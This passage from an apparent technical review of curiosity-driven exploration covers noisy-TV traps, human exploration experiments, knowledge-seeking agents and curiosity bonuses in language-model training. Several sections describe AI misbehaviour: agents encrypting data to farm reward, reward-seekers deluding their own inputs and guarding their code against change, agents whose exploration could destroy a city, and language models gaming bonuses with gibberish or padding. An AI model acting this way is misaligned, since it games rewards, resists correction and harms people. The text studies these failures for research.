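By step 400, the neural critic's estimate of the noise level in the noisy cells was within 5% of the true value of about 7.07. With this critic, the forward model's error in the learnable half fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for random network distillation on the position and 34,400 for one-step learning progress. A critic with a separate entry for each cell, which cannot apply what it learns in one cell to another, took 25,300 steps.

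One-step learning progress avoided the complete failure of the prediction-error reward but did worse than random movement in four of the five runs. The experimenters attribute this to the variability of single measurements. The reward may also have done poorly because, as in the coin-flip example, it tests the model on the observation it has just learned from, which makes noise look learnable.

If the critic's estimate for a place is too high, the agent stays away and may not correct it. The variance estimates of aleatoric mapping agents have the same problem. Random moves limited it in the grid, where every cell was easy to reach. The method has no results yet from video games or simulated robots, where a learnable place may be hundreds of steps away.

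### Earning the same progress twice

Neural networks often forget old material when they train on something new, and an agent can earn a second reward for learning it again. Suppose the error in a room falls from 5 to 1, climbs back to 5 while the agent trains elsewhere, and falls to 1 again after the agent returns. If the reward measures progress on the agent's whole history, the agent earns 4, loses 4 and earns 4, for a total of 4. If the reward measures progress only in the agent's current location, the agent earns 8, because the error rises while it is elsewhere and nothing is subtracted. Yet it knows no more about the room than it did after the first visit.

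Rewarding improvement over the whole history, as *Curiosity-Critic* proposes, only partly fixes this weakness in earlier rewards, because the history includes the room once for every visit. Each visit earns the error at that moment minus the final error, so the two visits earn 4 each. An agent that had remembered the room would have earned nothing the second time.

Setting negative rewards to zero creates another difficulty. The experimenters did this so that random fluctuations would not punish the agent, but it also stops the fluctuations from canceling out. If the measured progress in front of a noisy screen is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, it averages zero. With the negative values set to zero, it averages 0.05, so the screen becomes a source of reward again.

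Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula may not be the best one and propose counting the size of a change regardless of its direction. This could be useful when the world changes, since a rising error may mean there is something new to learn. But it would also directly reward forgetting. An agent that noticed all three changes in the room would receive a reward of 12.

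None of these experiments tested whether an agent learns to exploit its own forgetting. Learning Progress Monitoring should be less exposed to this problem because its forward model keeps training on stored observations. In the grid, the forward model trained only on the agent's current cell, and forgetting might explain an odd result. The agent rewarded for low visit counts spent 58.7% of its late steps in the learnable half but finished with an error of 5.588, while the agent whose critic had a separate entry for each cell spent only 32.0% there and finished with an error of 1.912. The experimenters say the count-based agent wasted too much time on noise, but it spent less time there than the agent that moved at random, which did far better. The order in which the agents visited the cells may have mattered more than the total time they spent in each half.

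### When to stop looking

An agent that has made no progress for a while must decide whether to keep trying. Herrmann and Schmidhuber studied how well past compression progress predicts future progress. Imagine searching for ever better descriptions of some data by allowing larger and larger models. Most increases in size bring nothing, because each extra bit in the model saves only one bit elsewhere. Now and then a larger model captures a real pattern, and the total description gets shorter. If the last such discovery came at a model size of m bits and the search has now reached t bits, the probability of another discovery is roughly

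p = 2^−(t − m)

After 10 bits without a discovery, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, and after 20 bits about 1 in a million. The formula is approximate because its exponent contains an unknown term that grows with the logarithm of the length of the data, so it is of little use for short pauses.

The chance thus falls exponentially with the time since the last progress, where time is measured in bits of model size. The proof converts this into running time using the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any computable function, so most of the running times in the theorem are physically impossible.

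The researchers therefore also ran every program up to a certain length on three simple kinds of computer: about 120 million programs for a system that rewrites strings of letters, 34 million for a grid of black and white cells, and 2.3 billion for a minimal programming language. Each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. In all three, programs that had gone longer without progress had less progress left to make, on average.

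The prediction also depends on what kind of data the agent expects. The formula holds if short strings are more likely than long ones, and also if data come from randomly chosen programs, but the second assumption gives higher estimates. If the current description is 100 bits longer than the largest model searched so far, another discovery is about 99 times as likely under the second assumption as under the first, and the expected saving is about 2,475 times as large. A third assumption, which also penalises slow programs, puts the chance of further discoveries near zero in theory, though the experiments suggested a higher chance.

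In this theory, the size and number of earlier discoveries hardly matter compared with how recent the last one was. Many practical methods instead use the size of the latest progress. An agent following the theory would rightly give up on a coin-flip screen, which has no pattern to discover, but it would also wrongly give up on the digits of π if a long search had found no pattern. Herrmann and Schmidhuber stress that late discoveries are rare on average but always possible. They suspect that for subjects like biology or the weather, where one discovery tends to reveal new puzzles, a long record of progress is a better sign of future discoveries than their formula implies.

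### What people follow

If people are curious about whatever they can learn, they should lose interest in random events. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik et al., 2021) tested this with an online game and analysed the choices of 382 participants. The game had four families of monsters. On each of 250 turns, the participant chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, a single visible feature determined the food. The second family also had an irrelevant feature. In the third, the food depended on a combination of two features, and in the fourth it was random.

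The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and said they would be tested at the end. The other 186 could play as they liked. The table shows how the two groups divided their turns.

| Family | Told to learn | Free to play |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature and a distraction | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features combined | 23.2% | 22.2% |
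| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

So the people who were trying to learn spent the most time on the family that had no pattern to learn. The instructions may have encouraged this, since announcing a test on all four families suggests that each has a pattern.

To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of a family as a weighted sum of the participant's share of correct guesses over the last 15 turns with that family and their learning progress, measured as the change in that share from the earlier to the later part of those turns. They fitted the weights for the 365 participants who mastered at least one family. The model with both quantities fitted better than models with only one for 71% of those told to learn and 74% of those free to play.

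Some participants chose families mainly by their success rate, preferring those in which they often guessed wrong. From about the 80th turn on, they increasingly chose the random family, much like an agent rewarded for prediction error. Only 35% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 64% of those who chose mainly by learning progress. The researchers grouped people by their choices, so people who were better learners to begin with could account for some of the difference.

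Other experiments found that people respond to novelty as well as learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. Participants were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more progress. Which environment they chose next depended on how much progress they expected to make in it and how new it looked. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), 102 children guessed where cartoon characters were hiding on a touchscreen, and they preferred characters that were newer or offered more progress.

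A noisy TV separates these motives, because an agent can keep finding novelty there after it has stopped learning. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an environment similar to a TV with a remote control. Participants saw one image at a time and clicked on one of three disks to get to the next. Six images formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that led back to the start. At the fourth image on the path, one disk led to a random image from a set of 50 others. From any of those 50, two disks led to another random image and the third led back to the path.

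The researchers recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57. Everyone knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and had to reach a goal five times. The researchers made two of the goals so hard to reach that participants could be expected to find only the remaining one, which was worth 2 francs for 21 participants, 3 for 19 and 4 for 17.

During the first search, participants learned to avoid the traps but spent more and more time among the random images. After finding the goal, the 2-franc group explored the most, and its searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. This group had a reason to look for a better goal. The 4-franc group had already found the best one, but some of its members still spent a considerable share of their time among the random images.

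Poor memory does not explain this well. When the researchers later asked participants to draw the connections between the images, 30 of the 57 got the entire path right, and at least 75% got each link right. The test included one of the 50 random images, and 28% of participants correctly connected it to the fourth image on the path. Half of those participants had never made that move, so they must have worked out how the random part was connected.

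Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four versions of a reinforcement-learning model. One had no curiosity reward, and the others added novelty, surprise or information gain to the money. Surprise and information gain have the same meaning as before. For novelty, the lecture *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, 2023) uses the formula

novelty = −log p(x′)

Novelty depends only on how rare an image has been, whatever came before it. Suppose a participant spends half the time among the 50 random images and half among the eight others. Each random image then makes up 1/100 of the images seen so far and has a novelty of 6.6 bits, while each of the others makes up 1/16 and has a novelty of 4 bits. This gap stays the same however long the participant continues, but information gain fades because after enough visits the participant knows that the next image is random.

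The researchers fitted each version to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty best explained most people's choices, with information gain second. The novelty model also came closest to reproducing 43 statistics of the participants' behaviour. It predicted just over 40% of individual clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. In an earlier study by the same group, *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), novelty also drove exploration before people found their first reward, while surprise made them learn faster.

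The novelty model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that it summarises people's choices without necessarily describing how they make them. The experiment also gave participants less feedback than the one by Ten and colleagues, which could have affected their motive. In Ten and colleagues' monster game, participants learned after every guess whether they were right, so they could follow their own progress. Participants searching for a goal had no such feedback, and unfamiliar images may have been the best available sign of a new route.

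Participants in the study by Modirshanechi and colleagues kept going back to the random part, even though they knew the way to the goal and some understood the random part. The researchers note that this contradicts a long-standing belief that people are immune to the noisy-TV problem. It also weakens the hope that an agent with enough general intelligence will outgrow the trap. Intelligence helps an agent recognise noise, but an agent that seeks novelty has no reason to avoid the noise it recognises. The researchers compare the 4-franc group to people who keep scrolling through social media when they have better things to do.

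Unlike an agent stuck in front of a TV, however, the participants went on to reach the goal five times, and they explored less when there was less money left to find. Their curiosity competed with other motives, which many of the artificial agents lacked. The attraction also varies from person to person. In the monster game, people who followed their learning progress were less drawn to the random family. The experiments suggest that whether a capable mind gets stuck on noise depends on what it is curious about and what else it wants.

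## Self-made puzzles and ideal knowledge-seekers

An agent rewarded for compression progress gets no reward from static. But a much more capable agent could build its own source of reward instead of choosing among things that already exist.

### The encryption argument

Schmidhuber spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in a talk titled *Compression Progress*, according to an attendee's report in Discover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, was in the audience. He recalls Schmidhuber proposing progress in compressing sensory data as the best and most moral goal for an AI, since it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky objected that the AI would make more of this progress by building devices that choose a random secret key, use it to encrypt a very regular stream of data, and then reveal the key.

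Suppose the regular stream is a million zeros. A common type of cipher expands a 128-bit key into a long series of random-looking bits, and flips each bit of the data where the series has a 1. Since the data are all zeros, the encrypted stream is the series itself. Without the key, the agent can find no pattern in the stream and needs about a million bits to store it. Once it has the key, it can instead store an instruction to encrypt a million zeros with that key. If the agent's compressor already contains the cipher, the instruction takes perhaps 300 bits, so the agent earns a reward of about 999,700. The device can then switch to a new key and repeat the process.

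The agent can never save more than a million bits on a million bits of observations, and the device lets it save 99.97% of them, so hardly anything could give it more reward. Science gives it much less. Newton's law of gravity, one of Schmidhuber's own examples, shortens the description of many falling apples, but a film of an apple also contains plenty of detail that gravity doesn't explain.

Schmidhuber estimates that a person takes in roughly 100,000 bits per second over a life of 3 billion seconds, or 3 × 10¹⁴ bits in all. Compressing all of that data to almost nothing would earn as much reward as 300 million keys would. A device that went through a thousand keys per second would match that reward in three and a half days, if the agent's sensors could keep up.

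The device has to choose the key, because an agent that chose it would already have it in memory, and the stream would be compressible from the start. The agent therefore has to arrange not to know the key at first, and nothing in the reward discourages this.

The reward also does not distinguish between finding a pattern and creating one. Schmidhuber meant it to cover artists, who create regular data as well as discover it. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) describes the pleasure of finding, after hundreds of failed attempts, a simple grid that determines the main lines of an attractive face. An encryption device also produces data with a hidden simple structure, but with far less effort per bit saved.

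### Why computing power matters

The device would be worthless to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. The encrypted stream has a short description from the beginning, and the reasoner could find it by trying every key. A real agent can't do this because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys of 128 bits, and trying them all would take about a billion billion years even at 10 trillion per second.

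In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) examines a version of the argument by Steve Rayhawk. A generator expands a random seed of n bits into a random-looking sequence of 2ⁿ bits (about a million for n = 20), and the agent later gets access to the seed. Looks shows that the reward depends on how the agent measures the complexity of a description.

If only the length of the program counts, the seed is worth nothing, because the agent can store the first few bits of the sequence together with a program that tries all seeds until one fits. This takes about as much space as storing the seed. If running time also counts, but only through its logarithm, as in Schmidhuber's speed prior, then learning the seed saves about log n bits, or just over 4 bits for n = 20.

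Yudkowsky's version does somewhat better under the speed prior because the key is long compared with the stream. A program that tries every 128-bit key runs for about 2¹³⁵ steps, which adds a penalty of 135 bits, while a program that has the key runs for about 2²⁰ steps, which adds 20. Revealing the key would therefore reduce the penalty by roughly 115 bits, which is still a tiny fraction of a million.

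These measures would remove most of the incentive, but only for an agent that can use the programs they refer to, and running for 2¹³⁵ steps is infeasible. An agent that has to reproduce its memories in a reasonable time must store the million bits until it gets the key, so getting the key really does save it that space. Looks therefore concludes that the problem remains for exactly the agents Schmidhuber had in mind, since his theory is about observers with limited computing power.

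The recent theory by Herrmann and Schmidhuber uses another measure, the length of the shortest program that produces the data within a given number of steps. By this measure, too, the stream is compressible before the device reveals the key, because a short and fast program that contains the key exists whether or not the agent has found it. But to compute the measure exactly, the agent would have to search through an astronomical number of programs. In practice its reward has to depend on the shortest description it has found so far, so it can again earn reward when the device reveals the key.

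A better objection is that the agent may not be able to repeat the trick forever. Schmidhuber's framework tests the old and new compressors on a history that already includes the revealed key. After a few rounds, a good compressor might have learned to check whether the bits after a random-looking stream are its key. It could then compress each new stream without further improvement, so the old and new compressors would do equally well and the reward would be zero. But a compressor that predicts its history strictly from beginning to end reaches the stream before the key. It improves only when it adds the new key to its own program, so the agent would earn the full reward every time.

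Whether one simple device is enough thus depends on the details of the compressor. If it isn't, the agent could build devices that each hide the key differently, so that the compressor always has something new to learn. That would take more work, and the agent would at least learn about ciphers, but it would still have little reason to study anything else. The argument also depends on ciphers that the agent cannot break. Nobody has proved that such ciphers exist, though most cryptographers believe they do.

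Looks suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that an AI would be rewarded for progress on books or human faces but not on random-looking sequences. Looks thinks this also describes people better, since most would find the seed of a random-number generator very boring. But the designers would have to choose the weights, so the AI's goal would no longer be pure curiosity, and a mistake in the weights could create a new favorite source of reward. Looks thanks Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussing the problem, but Schmidhuber seems not to have published a reply.

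Information gain limits the reward from the device in another way. If all 128-bit keys are equally likely, learning the right one raises its probability from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 1, and the agent gains

log₂(1 / 2⁻¹²⁸) = 128 bits

however long the encrypted stream is. An ideal Bayesian agent would gain most of this from the first 128 bits or so of the stream, which are enough to rule out nearly all other keys, and the later announcement of the key would tell it almost nothing. Even 128 bits is an upper limit. If the agent comes to believe that the device picks its keys by chance, each new key is just another random event and doesn't change the agent's beliefs about how the world works.

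### An agent that only seeks knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) asked what an ideal agent would do if its only goal were to explore its world. The starting point was AIXI, a theoretical agent invented by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, so that ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Unlike AIXI, which needs someone to supply its rewards, Orseau's agent is rewarded for what it finds out.

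Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare two versions of such an agent. Let e be a possible series of future observations, ν a candidate world, w(ν) the agent's current probability for that world, and ν(e) the probability of e in it. The agent's overall probability for e is the weighted average

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

An entropy-seeking agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

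−Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

while an information-seeking agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

Suppose the agent can either watch a coin-flip screen or open a door. It knows the screen is random, so the screen shows black with probability 1/2 in every candidate world. The room behind the door is red in half of the candidate worlds and blue in the others. Both plans are worth 1 bit to the entropy-seeking agent, because each has two equally likely outcomes. For the information-seeking agent, the screen is worth nothing, since ν(e) and ξ(e) are both 1/2 and the logarithm of their ratio is zero. The door is worth 1 bit, since the colour the agent sees has probability 1 in the worlds that remain possible but an average probability of 1/2 across all the candidate worlds. Once the door is open, the entropy-seeking agent watches the screen, while the information-seeking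 agent looks for another door.

In a world without chance, the two formulas give the same value. Every ν(e) is then 0 or 1, so all of the agent's uncertainty is about which world it lives in. Orseau's original agent was of the entropy-seeking kind, and Leike and Hutter report that both kinds are "strongly asymptotically optimal" in all deterministic computable worlds. This means that the value of what the agent does gets ever closer to the value of the best possible plan from its current position, where value means knowledge and not reward from outside. (Orseau's own proof covers only certain ways of setting how far ahead the agent plans.)

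*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) uses information gain to extend the theory to environments that involve chance. It proves that the agent does not count noise as information and that it learns the true environment, meaning that it learns to predict the results even of actions it never takes. AIXI has no such guarantee. It learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but it can remain wrong about anything it has decided not to try.

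The proof assumes that the agent can list the candidate worlds one by one, that the true world is among them, and that the agent starts by giving it a probability above zero. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. If it starts with eight equally likely worlds, it can expect to gain at most 3 bits in total. It cannot keep finding plans with an expected gain of a tenth of a bit each, because thirty of them would use up all there was to learn. Eventually no plan has much expected gain, which is only possible if the remaining candidate worlds agree about what each plan would lead to.

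Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids inescapable traps, since a trapped agent misses whatever it could have learned elsewhere. But the reward seems to make this caution temporary. Suppose a door leads to an empty room that has no way out in half of the candidate worlds, so that trying it would yield 1 bit. An agent that still expects to learn 100 bits elsewhere would lose 50 of them on average by going in. As it learns those bits, the loss shrinks. Once it can learn only from the door, the agent has no other goal that would keep it out.

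The agent has no goals concerning other people either. People appear in the formula only as part of the environment, which the agent can predict well or badly, and the theorem would hold whatever happened to them.

Small errors in the formula can also defeat its purpose. Leike and Hutter give an example with two candidate worlds and two actions, either of which may end the world. Action A shows 0 in the first world and 1 in the second, so it would tell the agent where it is, but in both worlds it has only a 10% chance of showing anything before everything ends. Action B has a 50% chance of showing 0, whichever world the agent is in, and so teaches it nothing. If the designer forgets to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, the entropy formula gives

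A: −2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.43

B: −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5

and the agent chooses the useless action. With rescaling, A is worth 1 bit and B nothing.

No real machine can follow either formula exactly. For agents that plan a limited time ahead, Leike and Hutter prove that an ordinary computer can approach a nearly optimal plan. Its provisional answers eventually settle on a good one, but there is no general way to tell when they have. Practical agents have to estimate their information gain much more crudely, for example by measuring disagreement between several networks. That measure was unreliable when a TV showed random photographs. The theorems show that noise need not attract a knowledge-seeker in principle, but they don't apply to these cruder estimates.

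### Agents that control their own inputs

Building a device is an indirect way for an agent to influence its own observations. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers what ideal agents would do if they could change their observations directly. Its hypothetical "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world and lets the agent replace any observation with one it chooses. The paper compares agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge.

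The first three agents have an obvious use for the box. LessWrong's *delusion box* article explains that a reward-seeking agent cares only about its inputs, so it would replace them with whatever signals the maximum reward, regardless of the effect on the outside world. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes could show itself that it had reached the goal. An agent that seeks correct predictions could show itself a blank screen forever.

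A knowledge-seeking agent would lose by doing any of this. If it programs the box to show a blank screen, it already knows what it will see, so ξ(e) is 1 and the information gain is zero. Worse, the box blocks its view of everything it might still learn about. The agent may have a reason to try the box briefly to learn how it works, but it has no reason to stay inside.

Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can read and change the agent's program. They found that the reward-seeking agent, under reasonable circumstances, acts exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, meaning to keep its code intact. The box lets it have the highest reward at every moment, so the only remaining threat to that reward is a change to its code. They concluded that only the knowledge-seeking agent "behaves completely as expected". By this they meant that it pursues the goal its designers wrote down,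 and they did not ask whether that goal is good for anyone else.

The result also depends on the agent's kind of curiosity. An entropy-seeking agent would use a box that produced truly random pictures. For an agent rewarded for compression progress, the best box would show it encrypted zeros and reveal the key only at the end. Both agents would be deluding themselves to satisfy their curiosity. Only a reward for information about the world itself gives an agent a reason to keep its observations undistorted.

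Another remedy applies to goals other than knowledge. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining what the agent wants in terms of its model of the environment instead of its inputs. An agent that wants a person to be healthy would then gain nothing from a false picture of a healthy person. This requires an accurate model, because someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may get hurt trying to dry their hair. Curiosity could help build the model, but the agent would then want knowledge as a means and not for its own sake.

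### The danger of trying everything

Most theory in reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. This is close to true in Atari games, where a curious agent that dies returns to the start. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption and asked what happens to an agent that explores enough to do well in any computable world.

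Cohen and colleagues consider agents that seek reward from outside and must, in every computable world, eventually do about as well as anything could from their current position. This standard is fairly lenient, since even an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it if nothing could do better from inside the trap. Yet they prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it has lost any real opportunity to destroy itself. For a capable agent, incapacitation would be a great loss of freedom, which they compare to that of a patient in a mental hospital whom the staff do not trust with a pen.

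The proof shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has pulled a dangerous lever ten times, without any benefit, and then never touches it again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives the highest possible reward forever after the eleventh pull. The agent cannot rule this world out, and if it never pulls the lever again it will never do well there. It must therefore pull the lever an eleventh time. The same reasoning then applies to the twelfth pull, and so on without end. If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 500 pulls is

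0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

and it goes to zero as the agent continues.

The theorem assumes that the agent's actual world has no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum, because an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. It also assumes that situations keep coming up in which some sequence of actions would cause destruction with at least a fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that meet the standard only on average over time, in which opportunities for destruction may still come up but become rare.

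The proof applies to any event that the agent could cause, not only its own destruction. An agent that could destroy a city would therefore eventually do so unless it lost the opportunity. The theorem does not account for the residents' welfare, and the agent would not need to be hostile to them.

The theorem does not cover pure knowledge-seekers, because they do not seek reward from the environment. But two of the best-known agents that meet the standard, BayesExp and Inq, explore by temporarily acting as information-seeking agents. BayesExp does so whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which it lowers over time. Exploration becomes rare as the agent runs out of things to learn, but it never stops entirely, and the researchers conclude that this exploration gets both agents destroyed or incapacitated.

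An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although this meant that he might be missing out on something wonderful for the rest of his life. AIXI can make the same choice, as a small example in the paper shows. One action always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing at first but may start paying 1 at some unknown time, and the agent initially gives this a probability of one half. With future rewards discounted by 10% per step, trying the second action once at the very beginning has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But after the action has failed at step 100, the chance that it will ever pay is only about 1 in 103. Trying again is then worth at most

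(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

and the agent does better to stop. It may be wrong about the second action forever, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given how dangerous exploration can be.

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. Instead, it sometimes asks a mentor, such as a person, to choose its actions for a while, and it is more likely to ask when it expects to gain more information from watching. Curiosity therefore determines only when the agent asks for help. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and that the probability of asking falls to zero. In a simple simulated world with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the agents that explore by themselves.

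The proof assumes that the agent considers the mentor's policy possible and that the agent doesn't plan further and further ahead over time. It does not assume that the mentor is skilled. But the designers must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they are worried about, because the theorem guarantees only the amount of reward.

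## Curiosity rewards in the training of language models

Engineers have added curiosity rewards to the training of language models. A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers now train these models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. The extrinsic reward usually arrives only at the end of a response, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

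### Why models stop exploring

In a common training algorithm called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each response receives an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of five responses is right, it gets an advantage of 2 and the others each get −0.5. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, like the agent that never found the goal in the nine-room maze.

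Success also reduces exploration, because each update makes the winning response more likely and the next group therefore contains fewer alternatives. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that was learning to answer questions with a search tool. The entropy of its next-token probabilities fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, and the model stopped improving.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* shows that when training makes a model's answers to some questions less varied, its answers to other questions become less varied too. The models gave fewer different answers even to questions they had never solved, although such questions provide no signal in GRPO, so training should leave the answers to them unchanged. Models in training at first solved questions faster than an untrained copy that made the same number of attempts, but they eventually solved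 fewer.

### A reward for improbable text

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, proposed rewarding a model for responses that it considers improbable (the title stands for Curiosity-Driven Exploration). For a response of T tokens, the curiosity reward is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ)

where π(oₜ) is the probability that the model gave to token t before drawing it. If every token had a probability of 1/2, the response earns 0.69, and if every token had a probability of 1/10, it earns 2.3.

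This reward is also surprisal, but of the model's own text rather than of anything in the environment. The model can therefore fall into a noise trap without a TV, by producing the noise itself. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model that picked every token uniformly at random would earn an average of 11.5 nats per token, the highest possible average. Training would make any particular piece of gibberish more probable and so reduce its reward, but freshly sampled gibberish would always remain improbable.

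Dai and colleagues warn that an unlimited bonus could lead to this kind of reward gaming, with improbable but poor responses. They therefore limit it:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the extrinsic reward, α scales the bonus, κ sets its ceiling and ω is a weight that changes during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ = 2 and ω = 1. The bonus can add at most 0.5, so gibberish can earn at most −0.5, while any right answer earns at least 1.

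The ceiling gives less protection when every response in a group is wrong. Suppose there are two wrong responses, with total rewards of −0.9 and −0.5. Their average is −0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so GRPO rescales the rewards to advantages of −1 and 1. A small difference in novelty therefore produces the same training signal as the difference between a wrong and a right response. The difference in reward would disappear only if both bonuses had reached the ceiling.

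Reducing the weight over time also mattered. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on four benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the share of the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Weight of the bonus | Average accuracy | AIME 2024, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% | 41.9% |
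| Constant | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| High at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6% | 48.5% |

When the bonus had a constant weight, the model's entropy kept fluctuating and the average score did not improve. The best schedule for the weight raised the average by 2.4 points. Its 6.6-point gain on AIME 2024 equals about two questions, so a lucky training run could explain much of it.

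As a side effect, the bonus kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, probably because a confident mistake receives less reward than a hesitant one. Under ordinary training, this difference in confidence gradually disappeared.

A second method in the same paper rewards disagreement among a critic's estimates. A critic is a network, used in some training algorithms, that estimates how much reward an unfinished response will eventually earn. Dai and colleagues trained up to 16 output layers of the critic on different samples of the data and used the standard deviation of their estimates as the bonus. With four or more output layers, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to between 48.1% and 48.6%. This method should be less vulnerable to gibberish than image-predicting ensembles are to a noisy TV, because the bonus disappears if all the estimates converge on the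 same low value, which they can do even when the text is new each time.

### Novelty among wrong answers

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, adapted random network distillation to language models. Their predictor takes the question and response as input, and its error measures how unusual the response is. When they used this error as a reward after every token, performance got much worse. Every response starts short but only some grow long, so the predictor was trained mostly on short texts and its errors on long ones stayed high. A model could then earn more reward by padding its response. They fixed this by scoring each response once, as a whole.

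Only wrong responses receive their bonus, because ordinary training already rewards the right ones:

bonus = 0.5 × (e − lowest e) / (highest e − lowest e) × 40/(40 + n)

The lowest and highest errors come from the current batch of responses, and n grows during training. If n counts training steps, the largest possible bonus falls from 0.5 to 0.25 by step 40 and to 0.07 by the end of a 250-step run.

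The researchers add the bonus after computing the advantages, so GRPO cannot magnify it. In the group with one right response out of five, a wrong response has an advantage of −0.5, and the bonus can at most cancel this. In a group with no right response, the bonus gives the model something to learn from.

However, gibberish is also wrong, so it is eligible for the bonus. Random network distillation normally gives less reward as a kind of input becomes familiar, but the formula above removes that protection by rescaling the errors within each batch. The most unusual response in a batch gets the full bonus if it is wrong, however familiar such responses have become. Only the factor 40/(40 + n), which falls as n grows, then limits the incentive to produce gibberish.

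A small reward for formatting probably helps as well. A wrong answer earns 0.1 if it is in the required format. If only four of five wrong responses use the format, the fifth gets an advantage of −2, four times the size of the largest possible bonus. Nonsense would avoid this penalty only if it appeared inside a correctly formatted response.

The method helped most on hard problems. In a puzzle where the model must use four given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 47.4%. On easier school mathematics, it rose from 80.8% to 82.5%. The paper's headline improvement of 22% on AIME 2024 is relative. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, or from 9 correct answers to 11.

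Responses also grew longer than under ordinary training before levelling off. Gao and colleagues attribute this to more complex reasoning, and the higher accuracy supports this explanation. But they also found that wrong responses tend to be longer than right ones. Because their bonus goes only to wrong responses, it may have encouraged length directly. An experiment that compared responses of equal length could separate the two explanations. A limit of 1,024 tokens kept responses from growing indefinitely.

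### Novelty inside the model

Another measure of novelty uses the model's own internal representations. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, take the numbers that the network computes just before choosing each token and average them over the whole response. This gives a vector h. If the responses seen so far have the vectors h₁ to hₙ, a new response earns

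bonus = hᵀM⁻¹h, where M = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₙhₙᵀ

I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. If λ is 1 and every vector has length 1, a response whose vector points in an entirely new direction earns 1, and one that repeats a direction already seen n times earns 1/(n + 1). The formula works like a visit count that also accounts for partial resemblance. During training, the researchers compare each response only with others in the same batch.

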